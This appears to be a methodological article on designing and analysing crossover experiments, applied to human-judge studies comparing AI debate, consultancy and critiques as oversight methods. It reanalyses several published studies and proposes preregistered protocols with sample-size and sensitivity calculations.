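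Small studies often have too little data to estimate every random effect, and the software may fail to find a stable solution. The analyst should then simplify the parts of the model that matter least to the comparison, such as differences in how fast overseers learn, before dropping the terms that let A's advantage vary.

### What a two-method crossover cannot separate

A crossover with the sequences AB and BA has only four average scores, one for each sequence in each period, however many judgements each person makes. Koner (2024) explains in *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* that four averages allow three comparisons. Estimating the effects of method and period uses two of these, which leaves one for all other effects.

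The earlier example with unequal carryover had averages of 68 and 71 for the sequence AB, and 60 and 75 for BA.

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Method (A minus B) | (68 + 75)/2 − (71 + 60)/2 | 6 points |
| Period (second minus first) | (71 + 75)/2 − (68 + 60)/2 | 9 points |
| Sequence (AB minus BA) | (68 + 71)/2 − (60 + 75)/2 | 2 points |

As before, the 2-point sequence difference could come from unequal carryover or an advantage that shrinks with practice, but it could also come from a difference between the two groups of people.

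| Explanation | A's advantage in the first period | A's advantage in the second period |
|---|---|---|
| Using A first leaves 4 points more carryover than using B first | 8 | 8 |
| A's advantage shrinks as people practise | 8 | 4 |
| The people who started with A were 2 points better from the outset | 6 | 6 |

Under random assignment, the third explanation could only arise by chance, but chance differences this large are common in small studies. If that explanation is correct, the crossover estimate of 6 is right and the first-period estimate of 8 is wrong. The first-period estimate is therefore not a reliable check on the crossover estimate in any single study.

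An analyst can replace the sequence term with a carryover term, which is 1 for people in their second period who used A first and 0 otherwise. The new model fits the four averages just as well, but its estimate for A is 8 instead of 6. If the analyst includes both terms, the software has to drop one or report an error.

*A note on misspecification in general linear models with correlated errors* (Wang, Cong and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial in which 48 people rated their vision with two kinds of contact lens on a 100-point scale. The new lens scored 19.9 points higher in a model without a carryover term (standard error 4.2) and 24.6 points higher in a model with one (standard error 7.7). The first period alone also gave 24.6, so adding the carryover term had discarded the benefit of the second period. In simulations with 20 people, a correlation of 0.5 and no actual carryover, the model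 without the term detected a half-standard-deviation effect about 55% of the time, and the model with it about 20%.

Collecting many judgements per period can help if carryover fades, because the gap between the sequences will then change during the second period, but lasting knowledge produces no such change. Testing people before random assignment is more useful. If those who start with A are already 2 points ahead on that test, the third explanation becomes much more plausible, and the analyst can adjust for the difference.

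Some analysts also add an interaction between method and sequence, hoping to detect carryover. In this design, that interaction is equivalent to the period effect, so it can't test for carryover. In the example, A's advantage is −3 points for people who started with A and 15 for those who started with B. The difference of 18 points is twice the period effect of 9.

### A carryover test that measured something else

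Zhang, Purwanto and colleagues (2026) made this mistake in *SmartWalkCoach*, a test of an AI app that accompanies people on walks. Twelve participants took one walk with factual guidance only and another with added encouragement, in varied order, and rated each on seven-point scales. They reported that encouragement improved people's feelings and that they found no evidence of carryover.

The carryover test was the interaction between app version and sequence (−0.444, p = 0.137). The paper describes a model that also includes period, but its results tables have no period coefficient. The model couldn't have had a separate one, because the version, sequence and interaction terms already account for all four averages (one for each version in each sequence), which can be calculated from the published coefficients.

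| Sequence | With encouragement | Facts only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 5.42 | 4.61 | 0.81 |
| BA | 6.31 | 5.06 | 1.25 |

The two differences are 0.44 apart, which is twice the period effect. Ratings therefore changed by about 0.2 points between the first walk and the second, and the test shows that this change could be due to chance.

Unequal carryover would show up in the sequence difference instead. The paper reports a sequence coefficient of 0.889 (p < 0.001), but because the model includes the interaction, this coefficient compares the groups only on their walks with encouragement. Averaged over both walks, the BA group's ratings were 0.67 points higher. Based on the published variances, the standard error of this difference is about 0.2 and the p-value is about 0.01. The difference could be due to carryover, a benefit that changed between walks, or a BA group that happened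 to contain more cheerful people.

The estimated size of the effect depends on the explanation. The crossover estimate is 1.03 points. The estimate from the first walk alone is 1.7 if A was the facts-only version and 0.4 if A was the version with encouragement, and the results tables don't specify which it was. The version with encouragement was rated higher in both sequences, so encouragement probably improved ratings, but a sample of 12 people is too small to show by how much.

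### Why testing for carryover first does not work

Even the correct carryover test is weak. It adds up each person's two scores and compares the average total in the two groups, so it compares different people with each other, which a crossover is meant to avoid.

A non-significant test for carryover is no reason to believe that carryover is small, because the test has low power. With 64 overseers, a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the carryover difference is about 6.5 points, compared with 1.9 for the crossover estimate of A's advantage. If using A first leaves 4 points more carryover than using B first, the test will detect the difference about 9% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 1,300 overseers. With 64 overseers, the test reaches 80% power only if the carryover difference is about 18 points, which would bias the crossover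 estimate by 9.

The statistician Grizzle proposed a two-stage procedure based on this test in 1965. The analyst first tests for carryover, at the 10% level because the test has low power. If the result is significant, the analyst discards the second period and compares the groups on the first; otherwise, the analyst uses both periods.

In 1989, Freeman showed that this procedure produces too many false positives even when there is no carryover, because it tends to choose the first-period comparison when chance has distorted it most. Suppose that the overseers who start with A happen to be unusually good. Their totals will be high, so the test may suggest carryover. The analyst then switches to the first period, in which these same overseers make A look better than it is.

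Suppose that the methods are equally good and there is no carryover. The carryover test is still significant 10% of the time, and the analyst then compares the methods using only the first period. That comparison is significant in 37% of those cases. Over all studies, the figures above give a false-positive rate of about 8% instead of 5%. With a 4-point carryover difference, the rate is about 19%, the same as without the test, so the test doesn't reduce the false positives that carryover causes.

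Neither larger samples nor a better carryover test fixes the two-stage analysis. Freeman found that with larger samples, the same problem occurs at smaller amounts of carryover. Kabaila and Vicendese (2011), in *The Performance of a Two-Stage Analysis of ABAB/BABA Crossover Trials*, studied a four-period design in which the carryover test compares people with themselves. In the worst case, the procedure's 95% confidence interval included the true value only 47% of the time.

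Koner attributes one correction to the statistician Stephen Senn, which is to set the significance level for the first-period comparison at 0.5% instead of 5%. This restores the intended error rate when there is no carryover. However, at that level, a first-period comparison of 64 overseers has only about a 25% chance of detecting an 8-point advantage. Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, rejects the two-stage procedure altogether and notes that people were still using it more than 30 years after Freeman's paper.

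Romano, Scanniello and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Noise on Software Engineers' Performance*, used a version of this procedure with both tests at the 5% level. In one of their experiments, 42 students fixed bugs in two programs, one in a noisy room and one in a quiet room, with a 30-minute break between them. The carryover test was significant (p = 0.036), so the researchers analysed only the first period. On a scale from 0 to 1, students averaged 0.48 in the quiet room and 0.31 in the noisy room (p = 0.024).

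That is weaker evidence than the p-value suggests. Even if noise had no effect, there was no carryover and the correlation between a student's two scores was 0.5, a significant carryover test would be followed by a significant first-period result about half the time. Both could be significant because better programmers happened to start in the quiet room. Also, all the students worked on one program in the first period and another in the second. If noise interfered more with work on one program than on the other, the carryover test could be significant without any carryover.

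### Reporting the result without a carryover test

Researchers can choose the analysis before they see the data, rather than on the basis of a weak test, and show how much the result depends on that choice. They should start by writing down what overseers might carry from one method to the other, how large the effect could be and which method it would favour.

*Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (Shi and Ye, 2023) discusses an HIV prevention trial in which young women used a monthly vaginal ring and daily pills, in random order. Someone used to a ring that needs no attention for a month may find it harder to remember a daily pill. A washout period might not remove that habit, and leaving participants unprotected during it would have been unethical.

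Shi and Ye show that the direction of the carryover matters. If debate leaves overseers with more useful knowledge than working alone does, a crossover understates the advantage of debate at first use. A finding that debate is better could then be trusted, although the study might miss a real advantage. If debate instead makes people too suspicious when they later work alone, the crossover exaggerates its advantage. A researcher who expects the first pattern should have evidence for it, such as a pilot in which people work alone after each method.

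The amount of bias also depends on which effect is being estimated. Shi and Ye compare the crossover estimate with the average of the first-period difference between methods and the second-period difference between people who stay with one method throughout. In the carryover version of the worked example, these differences are 8 and 12 points, so their target is 10 and the crossover estimate of 6 is 4 points too low. If the target is only the effect at first use, the same estimate is 2 points too low.

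The paper should also report the first-period result, whatever it is. In the worked example, the first-period advantage is 8 points (standard error 3.75) and the crossover estimate is 6 points (standard error 1.9). The two are compatible, but the first-period result is too imprecise to confirm that carryover is small. It is mainly useful to readers who doubt the carryover assumption, because it doesn't depend on that assumption.

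A sensitivity analysis shows how the result changes with the assumed carryover. The carryover difference biases the crossover estimate by half its size, so the analyst adds half of each assumed difference back to the estimate.

| Assumed carryover difference (A minus B) | Advantage of A | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| −8 points | 2 | −1.7 to 5.7 |
| −4 points | 4 | 0.3 to 7.7 |
| 0 points | 6 | 2.3 to 9.7 |
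| 4 points | 8 | 4.3 to 11.7 |
| 8 points | 10 | 6.3 to 13.7 |

The advantage of A remains statistically significant unless using B first leaves at least 4.7 points more carryover than using A first. If A is debate and B is working alone, readers can judge whether unaided practice could plausibly teach people that much more than debate does. This is more useful than knowing whether a weak test for carryover was significant. The researcher should choose the range of carryover assumptions in advance, because a range chosen afterwards can make almost any result look secure.

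A Bayesian analysis combines these assumptions into one estimate. Before seeing the data, the analyst specifies a prior distribution, which describes how likely different amounts of carryover are. If the prior for the carryover difference is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 4 points, the estimated advantage of A is about 6.5 points, with a standard deviation of 2.5. With a very vague prior, the estimate is 8, the same as the first-period estimate, and with certainty that there is no carryover, it is 6. Koner's review concludes that the answer depends heavily on the prior, so the analyst should justify the prior and report results for other priors. The ordinary crossover estimate depends just as heavily on the assumption that carryover is equal, so this dependence isn't a fault of the Bayesian method.

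### When people or answers are missing

In a crossover too, dropout can make two equally good methods appear to differ, for example if some of the weaker overseers use A but leave before using B. Comparing each person's results under A and B avoids this error, because the people who used both methods show no difference. But Li and colleagues found that 60 of 83 crossover trials in eye medicine reported results as if separate groups had received each treatment.

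Analysing only the people who finished can still mislead if the method helps some people more than others. Suppose that half of 100 overseers are strong and half are weak, and that method A adds 4 points for the strong ones and 12 for the weak ones, an average of 8. If 25 of the weak overseers leave, the average gain among the remaining 75 is 6.7 points. Of the 62 trials in Li and colleagues' sample that reported missing data, 52 analysed only complete cases.

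A mixed model can use the scores of people who left early, along with scores from a test taken before assignment. If the analyst lets the effect of A depend on that test score, the model can estimate A's advantage separately for strong and weak overseers. Weighting the two estimates by the groups' original sizes brings the average back to 8 points. The same adjustment helps when slow workers never reach the later questions, since the end of the practice curve would otherwise be based mostly on fast workers.

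The adjustment assumes that the weak overseers who left would have gained as much as the weak overseers who stayed. But people may have left because the method wasn't helping them, and the recorded scores can't rule that out. The researcher can vary this assumption too. If the 25 people who left would have gained 10 points less than the adjustment assumes, the average falls from 8 points to 5.5. The advantage disappears if they would have gained 32 points less.

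Abandoned questions are harder to deal with because people may give up for reasons that the questions' recorded features don't capture. Forecasts of difficulty made before assignment help, and so does a second analysis that counts abandoned questions as wrong answers. If the two analyses lead to different conclusions, the paper should report both results.

### What researchers usually do

*Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024) reviewed 67 experiments from 48 papers, all of which cited a 2015 guide that recommended mixed models for analysing crossovers. The review checked how each experiment dealt with four threats to validity: practice or exhaustion, the order of the methods, differences between people, and carryover.

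They judged that researchers had properly addressed only 29.5% of these threats and had ignored 47% without comment. Two experiments, or 3%, included carryover in the model, and no paper modelled all four threats. In the results section, the share of threats modelled explicitly is 23.8%, so the 29.5% presumably includes some that researchers handled in other ways. Papers that don't cite the guide probably handle these threats worse.

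The 3% figure is less worrying than it looks, because in an experiment with the sequences AB and BA, adding a carryover term would remove most of the crossover's precision, and researchers still couldn't tell carryover from other explanations for a sequence difference. According to Frattini and colleagues, the guide allows an analysis to acknowledge carryover without modelling it when the design can't separate it from other effects. It is more worrying that researchers ignored practice or exhaustion in 26 of the 67 experiments, since they can estimate a period effect in any crossover.

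Medical researchers often leave out the same information. *The Use and Reporting of the Cross-Over Study Design in Clinical Trials* (Nolan, Hambleton and Dwan, 2016) reviewed 218 crossover trials of treatments for cystic fibrosis and genetic disorders. Of the trial reports, 77% did not mention carryover and 78% did not mention period effects. Only four named a mixed model as the method for comparing the treatments.

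Readers can sometimes repair a poor analysis if the researchers share their data. Of the 48 software-engineering papers, 20 had never made their data available and another four had broken links.

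## Checking published studies of debate and consultancy

Several research teams have compared debate with consultancy using human judges, and debate has usually done better. To tell whether practice could have produced this result, a reader needs to know which judges used each method, how often and in what order, and whether they found out when they were wrong.

### Early studies with experienced judges

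The first experiments used very short debates, which did not make judges more accurate, according to Carro and colleagues. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues then tried longer debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They recruited 19 people, including 12 from New York University's debate team and six from the research team, to act as both debaters and judges. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they had not read. The debaters or consultant had read the story and could reveal short quotations from it. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04).

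The debates began in February 2023, but the researchers didn't add consultancy until June. By then, some judges had months of practice with the stories and the interface, which would make consultancy look better than it would have in February. But the consultants had also had time to get better at arguing for false answers, and the judges had practised reading debates rather than questioning a single adviser. Both would make consultancy look worse, so it isn't clear which way the timing biased the result.

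Michael and colleagues showed everyone the correct answer after each debate so that judges would learn from their mistakes and become as effective as possible. Their result is therefore about experienced judges who get feedback, and may not apply to overseers who never find out whether they were right.

The researchers added GPT-4 as a debater and consultant in July, so the AI debates and AI consultancies are better matched in time than the human ones. Judges were right in 78% of the AI debates and 80% of the AI consultancies. GPT-4 argued poorly and often repeated quotations, so this doesn't show that debate between skilled debaters is useless. But debate had a clear advantage only in the comparison between human debates and human consultancies, which were less well matched in time.

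The p-value of 0.04 also assumes that the 250 judgements are independent, although some judges were much better than others. The best two were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them. If the standard error were a tenth larger, the difference would not be statistically significant. Michael and colleagues acknowledge the uneven data collection and report partial controls for it.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked similar questions but used language models as the debaters and consultants. They trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, chosen for how well they agreed with other judges and explained their decisions. The study collected 6,476 human judgements, but only 953 came from the final test. The rest were practice judgements, about 184 for each person recruited.

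In the test, each judge had 47 questions to answer over four weeks. Judges were 88% accurate with debate and 78% accurate with consultancy. They were more accurate with debate both when they only read a transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions (p = 0.048).

Khan and colleagues gave judges no feedback after the initial training, to reduce learning effects. Without feedback, judges can still get used to an interface or develop habits, but they will find it harder to learn which arguments have fooled them. After so much practice, a few more questions probably wouldn't have changed their accuracy much, so this study is better evidence about practised judges than the 2023 study. The researchers randomised the position of the answers and which debater defended which answer. The main text does not give the order in which each judge used the methods, so carryover is still possible.

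### One session per person

In Carro and colleagues' single-session experiments, participants chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft, both before and after the session. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate and answered the same question again (p = 0.028). Among the 80 in the consultancy group, it went from 51.25% to 48.75% (p = 1.0).

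Each of the two p-values tests whether a single group changed, so neither compares debate with consultancy. One group can change significantly while another does not, even if the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The test between methods that the paper reports for human judges compares two versions of debate.

The debate group also started 10 points lower. If everyone had guessed at random the second time, accuracy would have moved to about 50% in both groups, a gain of 9 points for debate and a loss of 1 for consultancy. Comparing the changes therefore favours debate, while comparing only the final scores favours consultancy. Readers can calculate both comparisons from the published percentages, along with one that gives the two groups the same mix of people who began right and wrong.

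| Comparison | Advantage of debate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 9 points | −6 to 24 |
| Final accuracy, adjusted for starting answers | 12 points | −1 to 26 |
| Change in accuracy | 19 points | 2 to 36 |

All three estimates favour debate, but only the comparison of changes has an interval that excludes zero. The adjusted estimate is the fairest of the three, but it is too imprecise to establish whether debate works better than consultancy.

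Debate's advantage over consultancy came mainly from stopping people from abandoning correct answers, although the paper's title says that humans correct their judgments through debate. Among people who began with the right answer, 34 of 38 kept it after a debate, compared with 23 of 41 after a consultancy. Among those who began with the wrong answer, 19 of 54 (35%) corrected it after a debate, compared with 16 of 39 (41%) after a consultancy.

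The groups may have differed in other ways. Carro and colleagues describe assigning people at random to subtopics, but they ran the methods as separate surveys. Average pay was £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for this version of debate. Beforehand, 60% of the consultancy group held the correct general belief about the topic, compared with 51% of the debate group.

Across all five experiments, the researchers recruited about 690 people and kept 507. They excluded people who finished very quickly or failed an attention check, and removed others at random to balance the groups' beliefs. The attention check came after the debate or consultancy, so the method could have affected who remained.

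Debate participants also read a finished transcript, while consultancy participants had to question the consultant, which probably takes more practice to do well. The gap might have narrowed if consultancy judges had done 20 sessions with feedback and learned to ask for evidence against the consultant's answer, or widened if debate judges had learned to recognise weak rebuttals. Each person did only one session, so the study can't show which would happen or how quickly either group would tire.

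### Consultancy first, debate second

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. First, 68 people completed 448 consultancy sessions, an average of 6.6 each. The researchers then selected 51 of them who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well, and this group completed 448 debate sessions, an average of 8.8 each. Final accuracy was 60.0% after consultancy and 70.1% after debate (p < 0.01).

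Nobody used debate first, so the 10-point difference combines any advantage of debate with the effects of practice, carryover from consultancy and the selection of better participants. A person could have learned facts about masks from a consultant and used them in a later debate, because the researchers matched claims to the topics of an initial survey. The consultants also argued for the wrong answer about half the time, which may have taught people to be suspicious of confident claims. If people had grown tired by the second phase, the order would have made debate look worse.

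The procedure had no step for telling judges the correct answer. The lack of feedback would have limited what they could learn from their mistakes, but they could still learn how to question the AI or how it used citations.

Judges also gave an answer before each session, which offers a partial check on the effects of practice and selection. These initial answers were 61.4% correct in the consultancy phase and 63.2% in the debate phase, so selection and any greater knowledge of the subject had raised unaided accuracy by only about 2 points. Subtracting this leaves debate with an advantage of about 8 points. But unaided answers don't measure skill at weighing an AI's arguments, which practice and selection for good reasoning would be most likely to improve.

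Rahman and colleagues' mixed models included no term for period or trial, though a period term could not have separated the effect of the method from the effect of the fixed order. Two other analyses of the study's public data would be more useful. Comparing the methods among only the 51 people who used both would remove the effect of selection. Plotting accuracy over the consultancy sessions would show whether people were still improving when that phase ended.

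The same caution applies to the finding that debate helped people with mainstream views about COVID-19 most. Debate's advantage was 15.2 points for them and 4.7 points for sceptics, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

### Doing better than accepting the AI's answer

All four studies used the usual form of consultancy, in which the consultant is assigned an answer to argue for. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would therefore be right only about half the time, and almost any useful method would do better. Real AI systems are often right much more than half the time, and an overseer can match their accuracy by accepting every answer. *Confirmation bias* argues that researchers should check whether an oversight method is more accurate than always accepting the AI's answer.

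Its first study randomly assigned 192 people to four groups. Half read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer, before chatting with a language model, while the others only chatted. Within each half, only some people knew about a possible bonus. Everyone answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand.

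People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted the model's original answers (p = 0.007 for the difference). Those who read the opposing arguments reached 73%, compared with 69% for those who did not, but their improvement was not significantly greater. They did better on the questions the model had got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

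An overseer does better than accepting all of the AI's answers only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. In this study, people reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, but they rejected about 100 of its 576 correct answers. The 72 corrections also overstate their skill, because in 20 of them the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation, and in 12 others people had made a slip, already known the answer, broken the rules or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, people had drawn out contradictions or pieced together useful information.

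In general, suppose the AI is right with probability *q*. Let *h* be the overseer's accuracy when the AI is right, and *c* their accuracy when it is wrong. The overseer's overall accuracy is

*qh* + (1 − *q*)*c*

This is greater than *q* only if

*q* < *c*/(1 − *h* + *c*)

Three of the studies report enough detail to calculate this limit.

| Study | Judges' accuracy when the AI or consultant is right | Judges' accuracy when it is wrong | Deference is better if the adviser is right more than |
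|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 84% | 37% | 70% of the time |
| *Confirmation bias*, first study | 82% | 38% | 68% of the time |
| Michael and colleagues, human consultancy | about 88% | 60% | 83% of the time |

The first two studies had very similar results, although they used different questions and models. The judges in the third study rejected more wrong answers, possibly because they had more experience and received feedback, but they also had verified quotations and human consultants. The limits would also change if judges knew their adviser was usually right, because they would probably accept more of its answers.

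Debate can fail this test as well. Rahman and colleagues' judges were right 70.1% of the time after debates. If a model judged the same claims correctly 75% of the time when asked directly, a company would get more accurate answers by accepting the model's answers than by running debates. In 2025, *Confirmation bias* reported no known public study in which human judges using an oversight method did better than with open consultancy with a modern frontier model.

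### When deference looks like skill

Overseers can learn with practice to defer to the AI, and this may look like better oversight. If an AI is right 90% of the time and overseers see the correct answer after each question, they will soon notice that they are usually wrong when they disagree with it.

| | At first | After practice | Always accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80% | 98% | 100% |
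| Wrong answers rejected | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Overall accuracy | 77% | 89.2% | 90% |

The overseers have almost stopped catching the AI's mistakes, but the learning curve shows a gain of 12 points, so a researcher might conclude that the method teaches people to oversee the AI. A method that displays the AI's answer more prominently could produce this gain sooner and appear easier to learn.

Learned deference can't explain debate's advantage in the studies that made consultants defend the right answer half the time, because accepting every answer would not raise accuracy there. It is a greater risk in studies of realistic AI systems. To detect it, researchers should report how often overseers accept right answers and reject wrong ones, early and late in their practice. They also need enough wrong answers to measure how often overseers reject them, since an AI that is right 90% of the time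 makes only five mistakes in 50 questions.

People can beat both the AI and their own unaided score without learning to evaluate anything. Suppose they know the answers to 30% of two-option questions and guess the rest, so they score 65%. If the AI is right 75% of the time and they accept its answer whenever they would otherwise guess, they score 30% + 0.7 × 75%, or 82.5%.

*Confirmation bias* suggests that this strategy partly explains an encouraging 2022 finding by Samuel Bowman and co-authors that people working with a language model did better than either did alone. In a reanalysis of those data, people were less likely to answer factual questions correctly if they had exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. Harder questions might have led to longer conversations, so this doesn't prove that the extra conversation did harm. But if people were mainly filling gaps in the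 model's knowledge, their advantage would shrink as models learned more.

The second study in *Confirmation bias* gave people much more time to learn. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers researched 48 questions online, for about 20 minutes each. They all saw GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time. The researchers had told them the AI was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". A randomly assigned group also received AI-written suggestions about what to check. That group averaged 73%, and the group without suggestions averaged 74% (p = 0.19).

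The spread of the scores suggests that many people deferred to the AI. Without the suggestions, the standard deviation between people was 4 percentage points. If everyone had a 74% chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points. If everyone had accepted every AI answer, they would all have scored exactly 75%. Ten other people, who researched the questions without AI answers, also averaged 73%, but their standard deviation was 12 points, and the best two outscored all 106 people in the main study. This evidence is only suggestive, because differences in difficulty between the questions can also narrow the spread.

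After researching online, people were on average more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This could be confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

The study's data could also show whether people deferred more with practice, because each person answered the questions in a random order. The published mixed models compare people's judgements before and after seeing the answer and doing research, but they have no term for a question's position among the 48. A simple first check would be to compare the first 12 questions each person answered with the last 12. However, the researchers allowed substitutes, and at least one participant handed the work to somebody else. The practice curve for that participant would combine two people's answers.

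### The conclusion each design supports

The studies differ too much in design to be ranked by their accuracy figures. Each supports a narrower conclusion about overseers at a particular stage of practice.

| Study | Who used which method, and when | Feedback on answers | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 19 people judged repeatedly; debate began four months before consultancy | After each debate | Experienced judges did better with human debate, but timing may have affected the size of the gap |
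| Khan and colleagues | 21 selected judges had weeks of practice, then 47 test questions each | None after initial training | Practised judges who can't see the source text do better with debate than with assigned consultancy |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people used consultancy, then 51 selected from them used debate | No step showing the answer | Judgements were more accurate in the debate phase, for reasons that may include order and selection |
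| Carro and colleagues | Separate groups had one session each | Could not affect a later session | People became more accurate after a first debate; its advantage over consultancy is uncertain |
| *Confirmation bias*, first study | 192 people in four random groups answered four questions each | None described | At first use, chatting with the model was less accurate than accepting its direct answers |
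| *Confirmation bias*, second study | 106 people in two random groups answered 48 questions each over several weeks | None described | AI-written research suggestions gave no overall benefit, averaged over weeks of use |

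## Two complete protocols

Several weaknesses in the debate studies came from decisions made before data collection, such as having everyone use consultancy first. A team can avoid many of these problems by preregistering its study, which means publishing the design, the analysis and the planned conclusions in advance. Trials also often leave out how people's behaviour changes over repeated use. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that help people make decisions, only 51 of which dealt with such changes.

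The two protocols below are proposals built from the methods in earlier sections. Some of their planning figures are assumptions, which a team should replace with its own.

### Protocol 1: three ways of judging fixed answers

The first protocol suits an organisation whose reviewers will check AI answers unaided on some days, with AI-written critiques on others, and with debates on the rest. It estimates the difference in accuracy between each pair of methods, averaged over 30 judgements, for people who have had brief training and switch between methods. It does not cover reviewers who will use one method for months.

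| Choice | Reason |
|---|---|
| 72 overseers, each using all three methods | Matches the job, and needs fewer people than separate groups |
| All six orders | Each method follows each of the others equally often, as in a Williams design |
| Three sets of 30 questions, rotated | No set belongs to one method or one period |
| 18 combinations of order and rotation, with four people in each | Keeps the orders and question sets balanced |
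| Half of the AI answers are wrong | Someone who accepts every answer scores only 50% |
| One model writes all the critiques and debates in advance | Every overseer sees the same material |
| Critiques of up to 300 words | As long as one debater's three turns |
| Debaters write each turn simultaneously, and half the overseers see each side first | Neither side gets the last word or always comes first |
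| Overseers give no answer before reading the critique or debate | Committing to an answer first could change how they use the help |
| Hourly pay, with the same bonus for accuracy | Slow methods don't cost people money |

The debate format, with three turns of up to 100 words per side, comes from Carro and colleagues. They asked people to judge before and after each debate, but this protocol uses the unaided period as the baseline.

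On the first day, overseers learn the task by answering 15 questions unaided and seeing the correct answers, then take a 15-question test without feedback. A computer then assigns them to one of the 18 combinations. They return for three sessions at the same time of day, with at least one day off between sessions so that they start each method rested. Each session begins with up to half an hour of training in that day's method, including five practice questions with feedback. Overseers then make 30 scored judgements without feedback. They take a ten-minute break after every 45 minutes of work. Each session also includes three easy, unscored questions, one in each third of the session, to help show whether attention is fading.

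The timing comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), where people checked facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Unaided, they made about 25 judgements an hour. In a later round, where most people had AI help and the sentences were harder, they made about 14. At those speeds, 30 judgements take about 70 minutes unaided and 130 minutes with help. Each overseer would work for about eight and a half hours in total, plus breaks.

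### The sample size for protocol 1

The primary outcome is the share of the 30 judgements that are correct. In the first round of Jain and colleagues' study, unaided people were right 75.1% of the time, so 75% is a reasonable planning value. The other two figures in the second column are assumptions.

| Source of uncertainty | Planning value | Variance of the difference (squared points) |
|---|---|---|
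| Luck in answering 30 questions per method | 75% accuracy | 1.7 |
| A method helps some overseers more than others | Standard deviation of 6 points | 0.5 |
| A method helps on some questions more than others | Standard deviation of 15 points | 2.5 |
| Total | | 4.7 |

The standard error is the square root of 4.7, or about 2.2 points. The team makes three comparisons and adjusts for this with Holm's correction, as Carro and colleagues did. The smallest of the three p-values has to be below 1.67%, the next below 2.5% and the last below 5%. At the strictest threshold, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of (2.39 + 0.84) × 2.2, or about 7 points. That is similar to the rise from 63.2% to 70.1% that Rahman and colleagues found in people's answers after a debate. If the true difference were 4 points, the chance of detecting it at that threshold would be about 29%.

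More than half of the variance comes from the questions. Doubling the number of overseers would reduce the standard error to about 1.9 points. Writing another 90 questions and giving each half of the overseers a different set of 90 would reduce it just as much, without any overseer working longer.

A power calculation should be done for the comparison that the conclusion will depend on. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed 200 people to detect a medium-sized interaction between the method and people's prior beliefs. They analysed data from 507, but the interval for debate's advantage over consultancy in final accuracy was still 30 points wide, because only 172 of those people were in the two groups being compared.

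### The analysis of protocol 1

The main analysis is a mixed model like the one described earlier, with three methods, three periods and the first-day test score as an extra term. The team converts the results to percentage points.

It also reports how often overseers accept right answers and reject wrong ones under each method, and how long they take. Because 24 people judge each question under each method, the team can compare panels that use the same total time. At the speeds above, a majority vote of nine unaided people takes about as much total time as one of five people with help.

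With three periods, the team can estimate some carryover, which it could not do in a two-method crossover with two orders. Adding a term for the method used in the previous period raises the standard error only from 2.2 to about 2.3 points, so the team reports this as a second analysis. This analysis is valid only if carryover disappears after one period, but knowledge may last for the whole study. Estimating lasting carryover would raise the standard error to about 3.4 points.

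For lasting carryover, the team instead preregisters a sensitivity analysis like the earlier one. In this design, lasting carryover biases the comparison of two methods by half the difference between their lasting effects. If the estimated advantage of debate over unaided work is 7 points, the 95% confidence interval is 2.7 to 11.3. If unaided work leaves people with a lasting benefit 6 points larger than debate does, the corrected estimate falls to 4 points, with an interval of −0.3 to 8.3.

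### What the first period can do

The first period has only 24 people per method, which gives it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, or nearly 10 points if scores have a standard deviation of 12. That calculation ignores differences between questions. When they are included, the first period would detect a true 7-point advantage less than half the time.

The team should always report the first-period differences, with intervals of about ±7.5 points, as a rough check on the full analysis. It must not replace the full analysis with them just because they look better.

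### Planned conclusions for protocol 1

In the table, a change is "reliable" if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Result | How the team recognises it | Planned conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Steady advantage | The overall difference is significant after Holm's correction, with no reliable change within or between periods | The method is better for briefly trained people who move between methods |
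| Crossing curves | One method leads over the first ten judgements and the other over the last ten, and the change is reliable | There is no overall winner, and the choice depends on how many judgements people will make |
| Advantage only in the first period | A method leads significantly in the first period, but its lead then shrinks reliably and is no longer significant | The method helps at first use, and a parallel-group study should check by how much |
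| Unequal dropout | The shares of people leaving during two methods differ by at least 5 percentage points | The team claims an advantage only if it survives assuming that those who left would have gained 20 points less |

If the results fit none of these rows, the team reports the estimates without declaring a winner.

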